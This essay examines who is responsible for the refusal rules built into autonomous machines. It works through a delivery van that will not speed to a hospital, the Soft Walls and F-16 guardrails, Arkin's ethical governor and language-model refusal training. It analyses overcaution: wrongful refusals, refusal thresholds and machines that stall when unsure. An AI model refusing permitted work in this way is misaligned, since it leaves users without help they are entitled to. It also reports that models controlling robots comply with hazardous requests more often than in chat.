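# Designer responsibility for ethical norms built into autonomous machines

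## What it means for a machine to refuse its user

Autonomous machines such as self-driving cars, care robots and software agents act for long periods without human direction. Some makers build rules of conduct into the control software, so that the machine carries out most of a user's orders but refuses those that break the rules. The rules may come from law, ethics or local custom. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) defend this practice in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, arguing that a machine that obeyed every order would be less useful and possibly unsafe. But if people decide in advance which orders a machine will carry out, how much responsibility do they bear for what users do with it?

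### A van on the way to hospital

Suppose the owner of a small delivery business has a self-driving van whose software will not exceed the speed limit, enter a closed zone or carry cargo on a forbidden list. One night her husband develops severe chest pain. The hospital is 18 kilometres away along an empty road, which takes 18 minutes at the limit of 60 kilometres an hour and would take 12 at 90. She orders the van to speed up and then to cut through the closed zone, but it stays at 60 and drives around the zone.

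Real robotaxis have come close to this. In December 2025, a woman on her way to a university hospital gave birth in a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company (Har, 2025, *A San Francisco woman just gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi*). Waymo's support staff noticed unusual activity in the car, called the rider and alerted the emergency services, but the car reached the hospital before they did. Har reports no request to speed up. *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counts at least two births in robotaxis, besides other medical emergencies. The car would probably refuse a rider who did ask it to speed up. Waymo (2023) says it designs its driving software to follow the applicable speed limits, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway* mentions an exception only "for safety purposes in extraordinary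 circumstances". It is not clear that this exception would cover a passenger in a hurry, even one in labour.

The *norm set* is the collection of rules that the control software enforces against its user's requests. The *designer* is whoever decides what goes into it, which may be an engineer, a company or a public body whose orders they follow. The *deployer* is the owner or organisation that puts the machine into service and may adjust its settings, and the *user* is the person who directs it towards some purpose. In the hospital case, the owner is both deployer and user. A robotaxi passenger is only a user, while a single company may be both designer and deployer. Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, asks for a clear chain of responsibility from a system's decision to its user, owner, manufacturer and developer. "Designer" does not correspond exactly to either of the last two, because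 it refers to whoever has the power to decide the rules, whatever their job. If a ministry dictates a rule and an engineer only codes it, the ministry is the designer.

### Refusal, inability, malfunction and advice

In the strict sense, a machine refuses when it could carry out a request but does not, because its norm set excludes the request. Everyday speech uses the word more loosely. Slavkovik and colleagues work through ten examples of non-compliance, including one in which a home robot fetches no sandwich because its battery is empty and another in which the kitchen has no food. They describe both robots as refusing, although no norm excluded the request in either case. Similarly, if the van had a flat battery on the hospital night, the owner might complain about its maintenance, but she would have no complaint about anyone's norms.

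A machine is refusing its user if it would do what the user asked once the norm was deleted from the norm set and nothing else changed. The van passes this test because it would drive at 90 without the speed rule, whereas a van with a flat battery would stay put whatever the rules were. The test is harder to apply when a designer builds the norm into the hardware. A designer could fit an engine too weak to pass 60 for the same reason as the software rule, but the van would then be unable to speed. Geographic limits can also be hard to classify. When Waymo applied to test driverless minivans in California, IEEE Spectrum reported that passengers would be unable to select a destination outside an intensively mapped area of about 50 square miles. Such a car may be both forbidden to leave its map and bad at driving beyond it. The van in the example has a normal engine and a map of the whole region,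 so its case is clear.

Roboticists have tried to build the distinction into machines. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five questions that a robot's software should settle before it accepts a command:

1. Does the robot know how to do it?
2. Is the robot physically able to do it?
3. Can it do so right now, given its other goals?
4. Does its social role oblige it to do this?
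5. Would doing it violate a norm?

A failure on one of the first three means inability or delay. A failure on the fourth or fifth means refusal, provided the norm set includes rules about whose orders count. In Briggs and Scheutz's demonstration, a person ordered a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot replied that it could not, as there was no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that walking was unsafe. When the person promised to catch it and gave the order again, it walked. Briggs and Scheutz describe the robot as rejecting a command that it was "perfectly capable of carrying out".

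The robot nonetheless first replied "cannot", so the wording of a refusal is a poor guide to its nature. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies how language models refuse requests, drawing on older research into how people excuse themselves. A plea of inability puts the blame on the speaker, a plea of outside constraint puts it on some authority, and an appeal to a norm puts it on the person who asked. For the same event, the van's screen could show "unable to exceed 60", "the law sets a limit of 60" or "driving faster would endanger others", and the owner would place the blame differently each time. The message does not change who decided that the van would hold 60. Words also do not settle whether a machine will refuse at all, since *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that language models refuse hazardous requests far less often when they control a robot than when they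 answer in text.

Refusal is distinct from malfunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, philosophers widely hold that malfunction can be defined only as a mismatch between how an artefact behaves and how somebody intended it to behave. A van that keeps to 60 on the way to the hospital behaves as its designer intended, however badly things turn out for the passenger. In Texas, by contrast, officials documented at least 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, according to Har's report, and Waymo then recalled the software. Those cars broke a norm that the company presumably meant them to keep. Refusal and malfunction can also overlap. If the van's map wrongly gave a limit of 30 for the hospital road, the van would refuse to go faster because of its norm set, but it would also be malfunctioning, since its designer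 never intended it to drive that slowly there.

A machine that only advises its user still does what the user asked. A van that sounded a chime at 61 and then drove on at 90 would only be advising its owner. A refusal is still a refusal if the machine offers other help. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that disobey, uses the case of a supervisor who asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot may comply, refuse while voicing concern, or refuse and propose an alternative. Even if the supervisor welcomes the alternative, the robot has refused to carry the crate. Likewise, the van could offer to call an ambulance and meet it halfway while still refusing to drive at 90.

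Refusals also differ in firmness. A *hard constraint* is a norm that the user cannot override. With an *overridable constraint*, the machine warns or resists but complies if the user insists, much as the robot at the edge complied after a promise. Slavkovik and colleagues propose a scheme for deciding which refusals a user may override. She may override a refusal based on illegality if she understands that she is breaking a norm and accepts liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. She may not override one based on danger to bystanders or other parts of the environment. One of their examples is a robot taxi whose passenger, bound for a hospital, forces it to make an illegal U-turn. Speeding at night is harder to classify because the scheme allows the user to override a refusal based on its illegality but not one based on the danger it may pose to people crossing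 the road.

### Ends and means

An *end* is the purpose for which a person acts, and a *means* is whatever she uses or does to reach it. The owner's end is to get her husband treated in time, and the van and driving it at 90 are both means to that end. Chains of means can be long: speed gets him there early, early arrival gets him treated in time, and treatment helps him survive. Where the means stop and the end begins depends on what the person wants. Suppose the owner's teenage son borrows the van to feel it go at 90. Speed is then his end, so the rule that denied his mother one means of reaching her end prevents him from reaching his at all.

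Philosophers care about the distinction because of a division of labour that engineers have traditionally claimed. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the instrumental view, technology provides the means, and people outside engineering specify the ends. In the standard picture, design begins with a client's needs, which the client or society determines. Engineers translate these needs into functional requirements (what the device must be able to do), then into design specifications for its components, and finally into a blueprint. The encyclopedia entry calls starting from a client's needs an idealisation, since engineers set many design tasks for themselves.

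A machine's built-in norms can include requirements its owner never requested. The owner of a delivery van asked for a van that delivers parcels, but she probably never asked for one that ignores her when she is frightened. Somebody else added that requirement, and it governs purposes she formed only after buying the van.

The rules in a norm set also differ from the *technical norms* in engineering handbooks, which have the form "if one wants to achieve X, one should do Y". The van's navigation relies on technical norms such as "to reach the hospital soonest, take the ring road". A norm of this kind stops applying when the user no longer wants X, while the speed rule applies whatever she wants.

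### Legal, ethical and cultural norms

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sorts the norms that engineers may need to build in into the five categories listed in its title, three of which apply to the van.

The speed rule enforces a *legal* norm. A public authority posted the limit and can punish drivers who ignore it.

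The cargo rule enforces an *ethical* norm. Suppose the forbidden list includes loads of live animals in crates too small for them to lie down, which are legal where the owner lives. The manufacturer forbade these loads because it considers carrying them wrong.

The closed zone enforces a cultural norm. It covers a few streets around a shrine, and residents keep those streets free of vehicles after dark. No law closes them, so a stranger could drive through in an ordinary car, though people would mind.

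The kinds of norm differ in where they get their authority, and one rule can have several sources. The speed limit protects pedestrians, so a driver who ignores it may wrong somebody as well as break the law. The sources can also conflict, as they arguably do on the hospital night, when one can think that driving at 90 on an empty road is illegal but right because a man's life is at stake. Software that enforces only the legal norm cannot take the moral one into account. Cultural norms add a further difficulty because they differ between countries, and vans cross borders. Dignum cites research by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz according to which cultures hold much the same moral values but rank them differently. A manufacturer that sells the same van in two countries must then either write a set of norms for each or apply one country's ranking in both.

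### The argument for the designer's responsibility

The case for holding designers responsible runs in six steps.

1. A neutral tool leaves the choice of ends to its user.
2. A machine that refuses everything outside a norm set does not leave that choice wholly to its user.
3. So such a machine is not a neutral tool.
4. Whoever fixes which ends a machine will serve is responsible for its use.
5. Designers fix the norm set.
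6. So designers are responsible for the machine's use.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 6 follows from steps 4 and 5 if determining the norm set amounts to determining which ends the machine will serve. The conclusion therefore does not strictly need the claim about neutrality, but that claim removes the usual reason for assigning all responsibility to the user, which is that the tool would have served any other purpose just as well.

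Few dispute Step 1, which is close to a definition, though most philosophers of technology deny that any tool is neutral. One reply to Step 2 is that the van blocked a means to the owner's end but not the end itself, since the owner could still call an ambulance or borrow a neighbour's car. The word "wholly" makes the step easier to defend but also weakens its claim.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. A designer who rules out some uses still leaves thousands open, and the user picks among them. If the owner moves stolen televisions at a lawful speed through open streets, it is not obvious that the manufacturer is responsible. "Responsible" may mean blameworthy or merely liable to pay, and individual engineers often don't meet the usual conditions for blame, such as freedom to act and knowledge of the consequences. Step 4 also relies on the assumption that only people can be responsible,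 but some philosophers think a machine could in principle become a moral agent.

Step 5 looks plainly factual, and robotaxis offer it some support. According to Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed?*, Waymo's policy is to keep to the posted limit, with small departures for things like changing lanes, while a number of videos show Tesla's robotaxis travelling five or more miles an hour above it. The posted limit evidently does not determine what a company's software will do. But a manufacturer rarely chooses a machine's norms alone. A legislature or city sets the speed limit, and a deployer may change the machine's settings. Calinescu and colleagues want ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, regulators and users to take part when developers draw up the rules. Slavkovik and colleagues also sketch a machine that would start by checking commands at random and use the results to form its own patterns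 of when to consider refusing. Nobody would have written down in advance the full list of orders that such a van might refuse.

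## How norms are built into control software

Engineers have four main ways to make a machine follow a set of norms. They can remove forbidden actions before the software chooses among them, make the controls push back against an operator, check each action just before the machine performs it, or train a language model until it tends to decline certain requests. The designer makes some decisions in advance in every case, but with a trained model the designer may not know exactly which requests it will decline.

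### Removing options

The *planner* is the part of the van's software that picks its next action. It takes in the user's request and the situation: the van's position, its speed, its cargo and the time of day. If A(s) is the set of actions available in situation s, and V(s) is the set of those that would violate a norm, the permitted actions are

$$P(s) = A(s) \setminus V(s)$$

or the available actions minus the violating ones. The planner then chooses whichever permitted action best serves the request.

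Suppose that on the hospital night the planner can drive at 60 or 90, and through the closed zone or around it, which makes four possible actions. The speed rule removes both actions at 90, and the zone rule removes both that cross the zone. The owner cannot change the result by repeating her order, because the only action left is to drive around the zone at 60.

Besides the norms, the designer fixes the list of actions that the planner considers. If "drive to meet an ambulance" is not on the list, an autonomous van will never offer to do so, even though no norm forbids it. This is an inability rather than a refusal, but it limits the owner's choices in the same way.

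*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes constraining a system's choices with rules as the most frequent rule-based approach in the literature. Designers must choose an ethical theory before they build the machine, and the theory stays fixed while the machine is in use. This lets engineers verify the machine's conduct before anyone relies on it. But ethical guidelines are abstract, and software needs one definite interpretation of each. For example, the manufacturer of an autonomous van may object to cruelty to animals but only be able to program a rule about crate size, which would allow a roomy crate with no air holes.

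The formula also gives no guidance when every available action violates a norm. If darkness falls while the van is making a delivery beside the shrine, it breaks the residents' norm whether it stays or drives out. Charisi and colleagues describe one solution, in which the designer ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" and the software picks the least unethical action available. Separate software has to report which principles each action would breach. Such a ranking might have changed what happened on the hospital night, but only if the designer had ranked avoiding harm above obeying the speed limit and the software had counted a late arrival as a harm.

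Even when the filter works as designed, it controls only what the software commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested protective software on a modified F-16 fighter jet. In one test, they limited the load on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 times the force of gravity (g). When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the software kept every command within the limit, but the measured load still overshot by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responds to commands in more complicated ways than the software's model of it. Similarly, the van's software could command 60 and the van could briefly reach 62 on a slope.

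### Resisting the operator

A person flying an aircraft gives continuous commands, which software can gradually weaken. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed such a system for airliners, called Soft Walls. In newer aircraft, a computer already processes the pilot's commands before they move the rudder and other control surfaces. Lee wanted to add a database of no-fly zones, which the computer would compare with the plane's position.

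Space Daily's *Keeping Hijacked Planes At Bay* (2003) describes software that would add a slight bank to the right if a pilot banked left towards a zone. The correction would grow as the plane got closer, until the plane flew straight even with the pilot banking left as hard as possible. To the pilot, this would feel like a strong wind.

Soft Walls is a hard constraint. The pilot can push through the gentle early resistance, but could not overcome the system by continuing to push. Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism* (2001) quotes Lee as saying that the system "doesn't work if there is an off switch". In his proposal, Lee also rejected an override from the ground, because attackers might break into the radio link and because the person authorising the override would become a weak point.

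Pilots disliked the idea. Duane Woerth, president of the Airline Pilots Association, gave the main objection in Richard's *Soft Walls Technology Fights Terrorism* (2003). Anyone who certifies an aircraft component, he said, has to assume it will fail at the worst time, and the crew must be able to overcome the failure. Another airline pilot told Salon he could accept software that prevents a stall but not software that takes over navigation.

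Lee replied that such arguments underestimate the reliability of machines and that human beings are "not such reliable creatures". This may be true, but it does not fully answer Woerth, who was asking what a crew can do after a failure, however rare. Lee himself described a case that supports Woerth's worry. If an engine caught fire near a no-fly zone, the software might send that engine more fuel to steer the plane away, which would feed the fire.

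He had a better reply on control, arguing that Soft Walls leaves the pilot as much authority as is compatible with staying out of the zone, and far more than a system that lets people on the ground fly the plane. According to Space Daily, the project's side also pointed out that pilots faced worse alternatives, including being shot at. That comparison favours Soft Walls if governments are going to adopt one of these measures anyway, but it doesn't show that they should adopt any.

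The designer of such a system decides where the zones lie, how early the resistance starts and whether anyone can switch it off. Lee defended allowing no exceptions by saying that no emergency could justify landing on Fifth Avenue, and that it would be better to lose the aircraft and everyone aboard. Salon asked about quieter roads, where a pilot in trouble might land without hurting anyone, and whether wealthy districts would lobby for protection that poor ones lacked. Lee's own proposal calls where to place the zones "partly a political, military, and ethical question".

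The F-16 tests used a modern version of the same idea. Singletary and colleagues' software calculates a command u by blending the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from the boundary:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

The software simulates the backup turn from the plane's present position and calculates h, which is roughly the smallest safety margin that would remain during that turn. The designer chooses β, which determines how early the software steps in. When β is 1, the software has about 5% of the control at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1, and all of it when no margin remains.

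In September 2024, the team flew fourteen test scenarios over five flights. In one, the pilot flew up to a virtual fence and tried for about 25 seconds to roll the aircraft through it, but the software kept the aircraft flying alongside the fence. The team reports success in every scenario, apart from small overshoots such as those in the load test. The safety guarantee depends on a simplified model of the aircraft.

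The designers also had to decide how much authority to leave the pilot. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit during a test, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the system. A stronger blend would have smoothed the flight but left the pilot less control near the limit, and the team decided the pilot's control mattered more. In another test, the pilot disengaged the system, which a pilot could not do with Soft Walls.

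Software could make a van's steering wheel heavier to turn as its owner approached the shrine. She could still get through unless the designer let the software's share of control reach 100%.

### Checking an action before the machine performs it

Engineers can instead leave the planner unchanged and put a separate check between its decision and the machine's motors. This is useful when the planner is too complicated to verify, because the check can remain simple.

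The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an *ethical governor* for armed robots. Winfield, Michael and colleagues identify it in *Machine Ethics* as the earliest proposal for a practical governor of this kind, though Arkin had not tested it on real robots. The governor receives a proposed action and sensor data about the target and its surroundings. It compares the action with prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then allows or suppresses it. Arkin made suppression the default for lethal force, so the robot may fire only if its orders require it to and no prohibition applies.

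Arkin also let human operators override the governor. An operator can stop an attack that the governor would allow or order one that it has blocked, and an operator who orders a blocked attack takes responsibility for it. The governor's constraints therefore bind the robot's planner but not the operator. The designer still decides which rules the governor applies and what an operator must do to override them.

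A governor can also be limited to speaking. Winfield and colleagues describe a later robot, which Arkin helped to build, that monitors conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser. Its sensors detect loud speech, a patient getting up to leave, or an adviser asking the patient to take a medicine. In one scenario, the robot warns the adviser that the patient has reacted badly to the medicine before, but the adviser can ignore the warning.

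Any such check depends on what the machine can perceive. As Winfield and colleagues point out, a robot has to recognise that a person is at risk, and how serious the risk is, before it can apply any rule about risk. A frail person is in more danger than a fit one, and a nurse in the room also changes the situation. A rule that makes an exception for medical emergencies will not help the owner's husband unless the van can detect that he is ill.

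In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Gordon Briggs, who helped build the robot that refused to walk off an edge, credits Arkin with much of the field's initial work. The robot he and Matthias Scheutz built starts from a spoken order and tests it against the five conditions: knowledge, physical capacity, timing, social role and permissibility. On the hospital night, the owner's order to speed up would meet every condition except permissibility. The van has the knowledge and the engine to drive at 90, has no competing job and takes orders from its owner.

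Briggs and Scheutz combine the last two conditions in one rule:

$$\text{obl}(\alpha,\varphi) \wedge \neg\,\text{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi) \Rightarrow \text{goal}(\alpha,\varphi)$$

A robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no permission to leave it undone. The obligation comes from the role of the person giving the order. A supervisor can create obligations for most goals, but only an administrator can create them for certain reserved goals. A safety norm permits the robot to leave undone any goal that might harm someone, including the robot itself. An unsafe order therefore becomes optional rather than forbidden, and the robot does not adopt optional goals.

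The demonstration software also explains why the robot gave two different reasons for standing still. The first order to walk passed the rule because the robot had no information about any danger. Its walking program then switched on the sonar, detected nothing ahead to stand on and stopped, so the robot reported that it could not walk. The software stored that fact. When the order came again, the stored fact made walking count as unsafe, so the robot rejected the order before trying to walk.

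The person's promise to catch the robot worked because Briggs and Scheutz had allowed an exception to the rule about edges. None of their published rules checks whether the speaker is honest or strong enough to catch a robot. If the van's manufacturer wrote an exception for medical emergencies that worked the same way, the owner or her teenage son could use it just by saying that the owner's husband was ill.

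### Training a language model to decline

Makers of language models rely heavily on training, in which the designer supplies examples and scores instead of a complete list of forbidden actions. Machine ethics researchers tried this on a small scale before current models existed. Charisi and colleagues describe a system that was given pairs of actions, one more ethical than the other, with whole numbers recording how much harm, benefit or respect for autonomy each involved. The system derived a general rule from these cases. Another system learned by reward and punishment which of two actions was more moral.

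Suppose the van's manufacturer adds a voice assistant that runs on a language model and turns speech into orders for the planner. As of 2025 and 2026, training such a model to decline typically goes through these steps:

1. The developer writes a policy on what the model should and should not help with. Some companies publish theirs.
2. People, or other models, write sample requests and the replies the policy calls for, and training makes similar replies more likely.
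3. The model answers many more requests, and human raters or another model score the answers. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The developer tests the model on requests it has not seen, corrects the policy or the examples, and repeats the training.

When a passenger speaks, the model takes in her words, the conversation so far and any instructions from the deployer. It may then send an order to the planner, refuse, or give a partial answer. The model need not look up any rule to do this, because training has changed the numbers inside it so that some inputs tend to produce refusals. Some developers also train the model to reason in writing about the policy before it replies, and many add a separate program that screens requests and answers, much as a governor would.

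The designer here sets the policy, the examples and the scoring, but nobody can tell from these exactly which requests the model will refuse. Developers therefore need two kinds of test. To find *wrongful compliance*, where the model helps although it should not, they use requests that the policy excludes, such as a lift for a passenger who calls his crates of live animals "garden supplies". To find *wrongful refusal*, they use acceptable requests that resemble bad ones, such as a lift into town for a passenger who says she could murder a curry.

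A model may do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. For example, a model that refused everything would never comply wrongly, but would also refuse legitimate requests. The results also depend on the setting. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* found that models refuse hazardous requests less often when they control a robot, so a manufacturer that tested the van's assistant only by typing to it could get too favourable a result.

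### Wrongful refusals and where to set the threshold

The speed rule compares the speedometer reading with the speed limit on the map, so it fails only if one of them is wrong. Other norms require a judgment, such as whether a blurred camera image shows a crate of animals. Whichever method the designer uses, the software must then estimate how likely a request is to break the norm, and it will sometimes be wrong.

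Suppose a fleet of vans receives 10,000 requests, of which 1%, or 100, violate the norms built into its control software. The software refuses 95 of these and lets 5 through, but it also wrongly refuses 2% of the 9,900 acceptable requests, or 198. About two thirds of its 293 refusals are therefore mistakes.

Software that is right about 98% of the time can still refuse more acceptable requests than bad ones, because acceptable requests outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. The share of refusals that are mistaken also depends on who uses the vans, and it is highest when the users are honest. If 10% of requests were bad, the same software would make 1,130 refusals, of which only 180, or 16%, would be mistakes.

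These figures measure errors against the norm set, not against what would have been right. The van's refusal to drive at 90 to the hospital counts among the 95 successes because the speed rule excludes the request. A wrongful refusal could occur on the same night if the owner laid her husband on the floor of the cargo area and the software classified him as an animal without enough room and refused to move.

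Someone also has to judge what counts as an error. In a test reported by Winfield and colleagues, five ethicists reviewed the decisions of the system that learned from pairs of actions. Their agreement with it ranged from 75% to 100%, and was lowest on whether a health worker should accept a patient's decision about treatment as final or try to change the patient's mind. If experts disagree about the right answer, they may also disagree about whether a system's refusal was wrongful.

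The designer can change the balance of errors by moving the *threshold*, the estimated probability of a violation at which the software refuses. Lowering it makes the software stricter. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two show what might happen at different thresholds.

| Setting | Bad requests stopped (of 100) | Bad requests let through | Acceptable requests refused (of 9,900) | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
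|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | 50 | 38% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 198 | 68% |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | 495 | 83% |

Going from lenient to middle stops 15 more bad requests but adds 148 wrongful refusals, or about 10 for each bad request stopped. Going from middle to strict stops only 4 more and adds 297 wrongful refusals, or about 74 for each. Better software could reduce both kinds of error at once, but with any given software the designer has to trade one for the other.

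Whether 74 is too many depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let M be the harm done when a bad request gets through, R the harm done by a wrongful refusal, and p the software's estimate that the request is bad. Complying has an expected cost of p × M, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. Refusing is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{R}{R+M}$$

If letting a bad request through is as harmful as refusing a good one, the software should refuse only when a violation is more likely than not. If letting a bad request through is 9 times as harmful, the software should refuse when the probability of a violation is above 10%, and if it is 99 times as harmful, above 1%.

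The designer can learn from tests how often each error occurs, but not how to weigh M against R. Wrongful refusals harm users, while wrongful compliance mostly harms others, such as pedestrians, the residents near the shrine, and the animals in the crates. In setting the threshold, the designer therefore makes a moral choice about how much inconvenience or danger users should accept to protect these others.

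A single threshold also gives every wrongful refusal the same weight, even though 197 of them may only delay a parcel while another delays a dying man. A designer can instead set a separate threshold for each norm, or let users override the less dangerous refusals. An override greatly reduces the harm a wrongful refusal does to an honest user, but a dishonest user can also use it to get past a correct refusal.

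Designers cannot avoid the choice by having the machine do nothing whenever it is in doubt. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, discuss a similar proposal, that machines should not act autonomously where people disagree about the most ethical course. They answer that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension, as the debate over active and passive euthanasia shows, and that an idle machine does none of the good it could have done. A van that stops whenever its software is unsure still has a threshold for stopping, set very low, and this mostly burdens its users.

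## Does a refusing machine determine its user's ends?

According to step 2 of the argument for the designer's responsibility, a machine that refuses everything outside a norm set does not leave the choice of ends wholly to its user. A bolder version would be that the machine determines her ends, and "determine" could mean any of four things. A refusal might:

- block one means to her end and leave others open;
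- make her end unreachable;
- change what she wants;
- select an end for her.

On the hospital night, which of these things the van's refusal does to its owner depends partly on what else she could do.

### Blocked means and unreachable ends

The actions open to a user in a given situation with a given machine make up her *option set*. Let M(e) be the options that would achieve an end e, and let R be the options that a refusal removes. The refusal blocks a means if it removes some of M(e) but not all of it. It makes the end unreachable if

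$$M(e) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad M(e) \setminus R = \varnothing$$

that is, if she had some way of achieving the end before the refusal and has none after it. The first condition is there because a refusal takes nothing from a user who could not have reached her end anyway.

Suppose the doctors can save the husband only if he arrives within a certain number of minutes. The van takes 18 minutes at 60 and would take 12 at 90. If he has 20 minutes, the refusal blocks a means and adds six frightening minutes to the couple's drive. If he has 15, it makes the end unreachable, provided there is no other way to get him there in time. If he has only 10, driving at 90 would not have saved him either.

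Other vehicles change the result. Suppose the neighbour's car takes 3 minutes to fetch, and that any ordinary car can do 90.

| Other vehicle | Fastest arrival once the van refuses | Deadlines the refusal makes her miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 minutes | 12 to just under 18 minutes |
| Neighbour's ordinary car | 15 minutes | 12 to just under 15 minutes |
| Her own ordinary car, ready to leave | 12 minutes | None |
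| Neighbour's car, with the same speed rule as the van | 18 minutes | 12 to just under 18 minutes |

In the last row, the neighbour's car is useless to her because its designer made the same choice as the van's. Any single manufacturer can truthfully say that its customers are free to use another vehicle, but if all manufacturers adopted the same rule, those other vehicles would also refuse.

Nobody knows the deadline on the night itself, so the machine's refusal reduces the owner's chance of success. The difference between blocking a means and making an end unreachable is therefore often one of degree.

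Jamie Susskind, a barrister who writes about politics and technology, used almost the same case in a talk. According to NEXT Conference's *Jamie Susskind* (2019), he asked the audience to imagine rushing to hospital in a car whose code prevents it from breaking the speed limit. He also said that Barack Obama gave Gordon Brown, then the British prime minister, 20 DVDs of classic films, which Brown found at home he couldn't play because of region locks. Susskind uses both cases to show how hard it is to get around rules in code, but they affect a person's ends differently. The lock blocked one means of watching the films, and Brown could presumably have bought British copies, whereas the person rushing to hospital may have no other way to get there in time.

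### Closing an option and putting a price on it

Hildebrandt (2008), in *Legal and Technological Normativity*, offers a reason to think that the van takes from its owner something she had a right to, even though the law also forbids her to drive at 90. She borrows a distinction from legal philosophy between regulative and constitutive rules. A *regulative* rule governs something that people can do whether or not they follow the rule. A driver who breaks the speed limit, for example, is still driving. A *constitutive* rule determines what counts as doing the thing at all. Where the law requires couples to register a marriage, a couple who skip the registry are not married.

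Hildebrandt also applies the terms "regulative" and "constitutive" to devices. A display that shows a household how much energy it is using is regulative, since the residents can ignore it. A system that blocks the dishwasher once consumption passes a threshold is constitutive, because it rules out non-compliance. Similarly, she classes a car that cannot exceed the speed limit as constitutive and one whose accelerator merely becomes harder to press as regulative. Constitutive devices correspond to hard constraints and regulative devices to overridable ones.

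Written law can hardly ever be constitutive of driving in this sense. Hildebrandt points out that a driver can still drive after a court takes away her licence. A device that detects fatigue and cuts the motor would take away that ability. Hildebrandt reports that some legal scholars fear such enforcement could eradicate human freedom by making crime impossible.

However, a machine can rule out an action without ruling out the user's end. Hildebrandt's residents can wash the dishes by hand or wait until the next day. The block fully determines whether they use the dishwasher but hardly affects whether they end up with clean plates. Similarly, the norm set fully determined what the van did on the hospital night, but it did not determine the owner's end. Whether she could reach that end depended on the deadline and the neighbour.

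Political theorists draw a similar line between coercion and force. To coerce someone is to threaten her with a penalty, and to use force is to remove the option. Jamie Susskind classes a car that will not speed as force. In the Carnegie Council's *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018), he describes a world of cars that refuse to speed or park illegally as "very different" from the present one, although the traffic rules may be the same.

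A penalty, unlike a refusal, lets drivers weigh their own purposes against it. If the fine for driving at 90 were €200, the owner of an ordinary car would pay it gladly to save her husband, while her son would probably decide that the thrill was not worth the money. The van would keep both of them to the limit, because its designer has ranked obeying the limit above every purpose a user might have. The designer's ranking thus replaces the user's own.

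This is the best case for saying that a hard constraint determines something about ends as well as actions. It needs some qualification, because a severe enough penalty also leaves people little real choice, though a rich driver can ignore a fine that would ruin a poor one. Replacing the user's ranking can be justified, since people crossing the road would bear much of the risk and she may not weigh it fairly, but the designer is still overruling her.

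### Changing what the user wants

The French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour rejected the idea that technology supplies only means. In *Morality and Technology* (2002), he argues that a person who uses a technique takes a detour. She sets out towards a goal, meets obstacles, learns to handle tools and often ends up wanting something other than what she first had in mind. People rarely notice, he suggests, because of "a slipping of the will", in which the new means change the end and people come to want the new end. Even a hammer gives the person who picks it up ideas for action she did not have before.

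The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed this into a theory of *technological mediation*, which holds that artefacts help to shape what people perceive and do. His *Materializing Morality* (2006) gives the example of someone who buys a microwave oven to prepare meals quickly and may end up regularly eating instant meals alone, which nobody intended. Similarly, a gun may turn a wish for revenge into a plan to kill. Verbeek holds that artefacts invite some actions and inhibit others, and a machine's refusal looks like an extreme case of inhibition.

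The van could plausibly change its owner in this way over several years. Suppose she once promised customers delivery within the hour. She cannot keep that promise unless the van speeds, so she switches to next-day delivery, hires fewer people and gets used to a calmer life. Eventually she would not go back to one-hour deliveries even with a faster van. The speed rule has then helped to change her end. It does not change her end on the hospital night, when she still wants what she wanted before the refusal. At most she adopts a different intermediate goal, such as meeting an ambulance on the road.

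Latour's own desk is a good test of his claim. Its maker built it so that no drawer opens unless the other two are fully shut. Latour wrote that he had obeyed this rule 20 times a day for 10 years, and that he obeyed no other moral law so strictly. But he still wanted to leave the drawers open. He complained about the desk and would have disabled the mechanism if he had known how. So a machine can control someone's conduct almost completely without changing what he wants.

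It can be hard to tell whether a machine has changed what its user wants or only stopped her from doing it. In an earlier essay on seat belts, Latour imagined an engineer who connects the ignition to a sensor in the belt, so that the car will not start until the driver has fastened it. A watching policeman could not distinguish this driver from one who buckles up out of habit. Similarly, the records of an owner whose van limits her to 60 might show that she never exceeds it, whether she has lost interest in speed or resents the van every day. It would help to see how she drives another vehicle. If she borrowed the neighbour's ordinary car for a routine delivery and drove at 90 as soon as the road was clear, the van had only been stopping her. If she kept to 60, her wishes might have changed, though she might also just be afraid of a fine.

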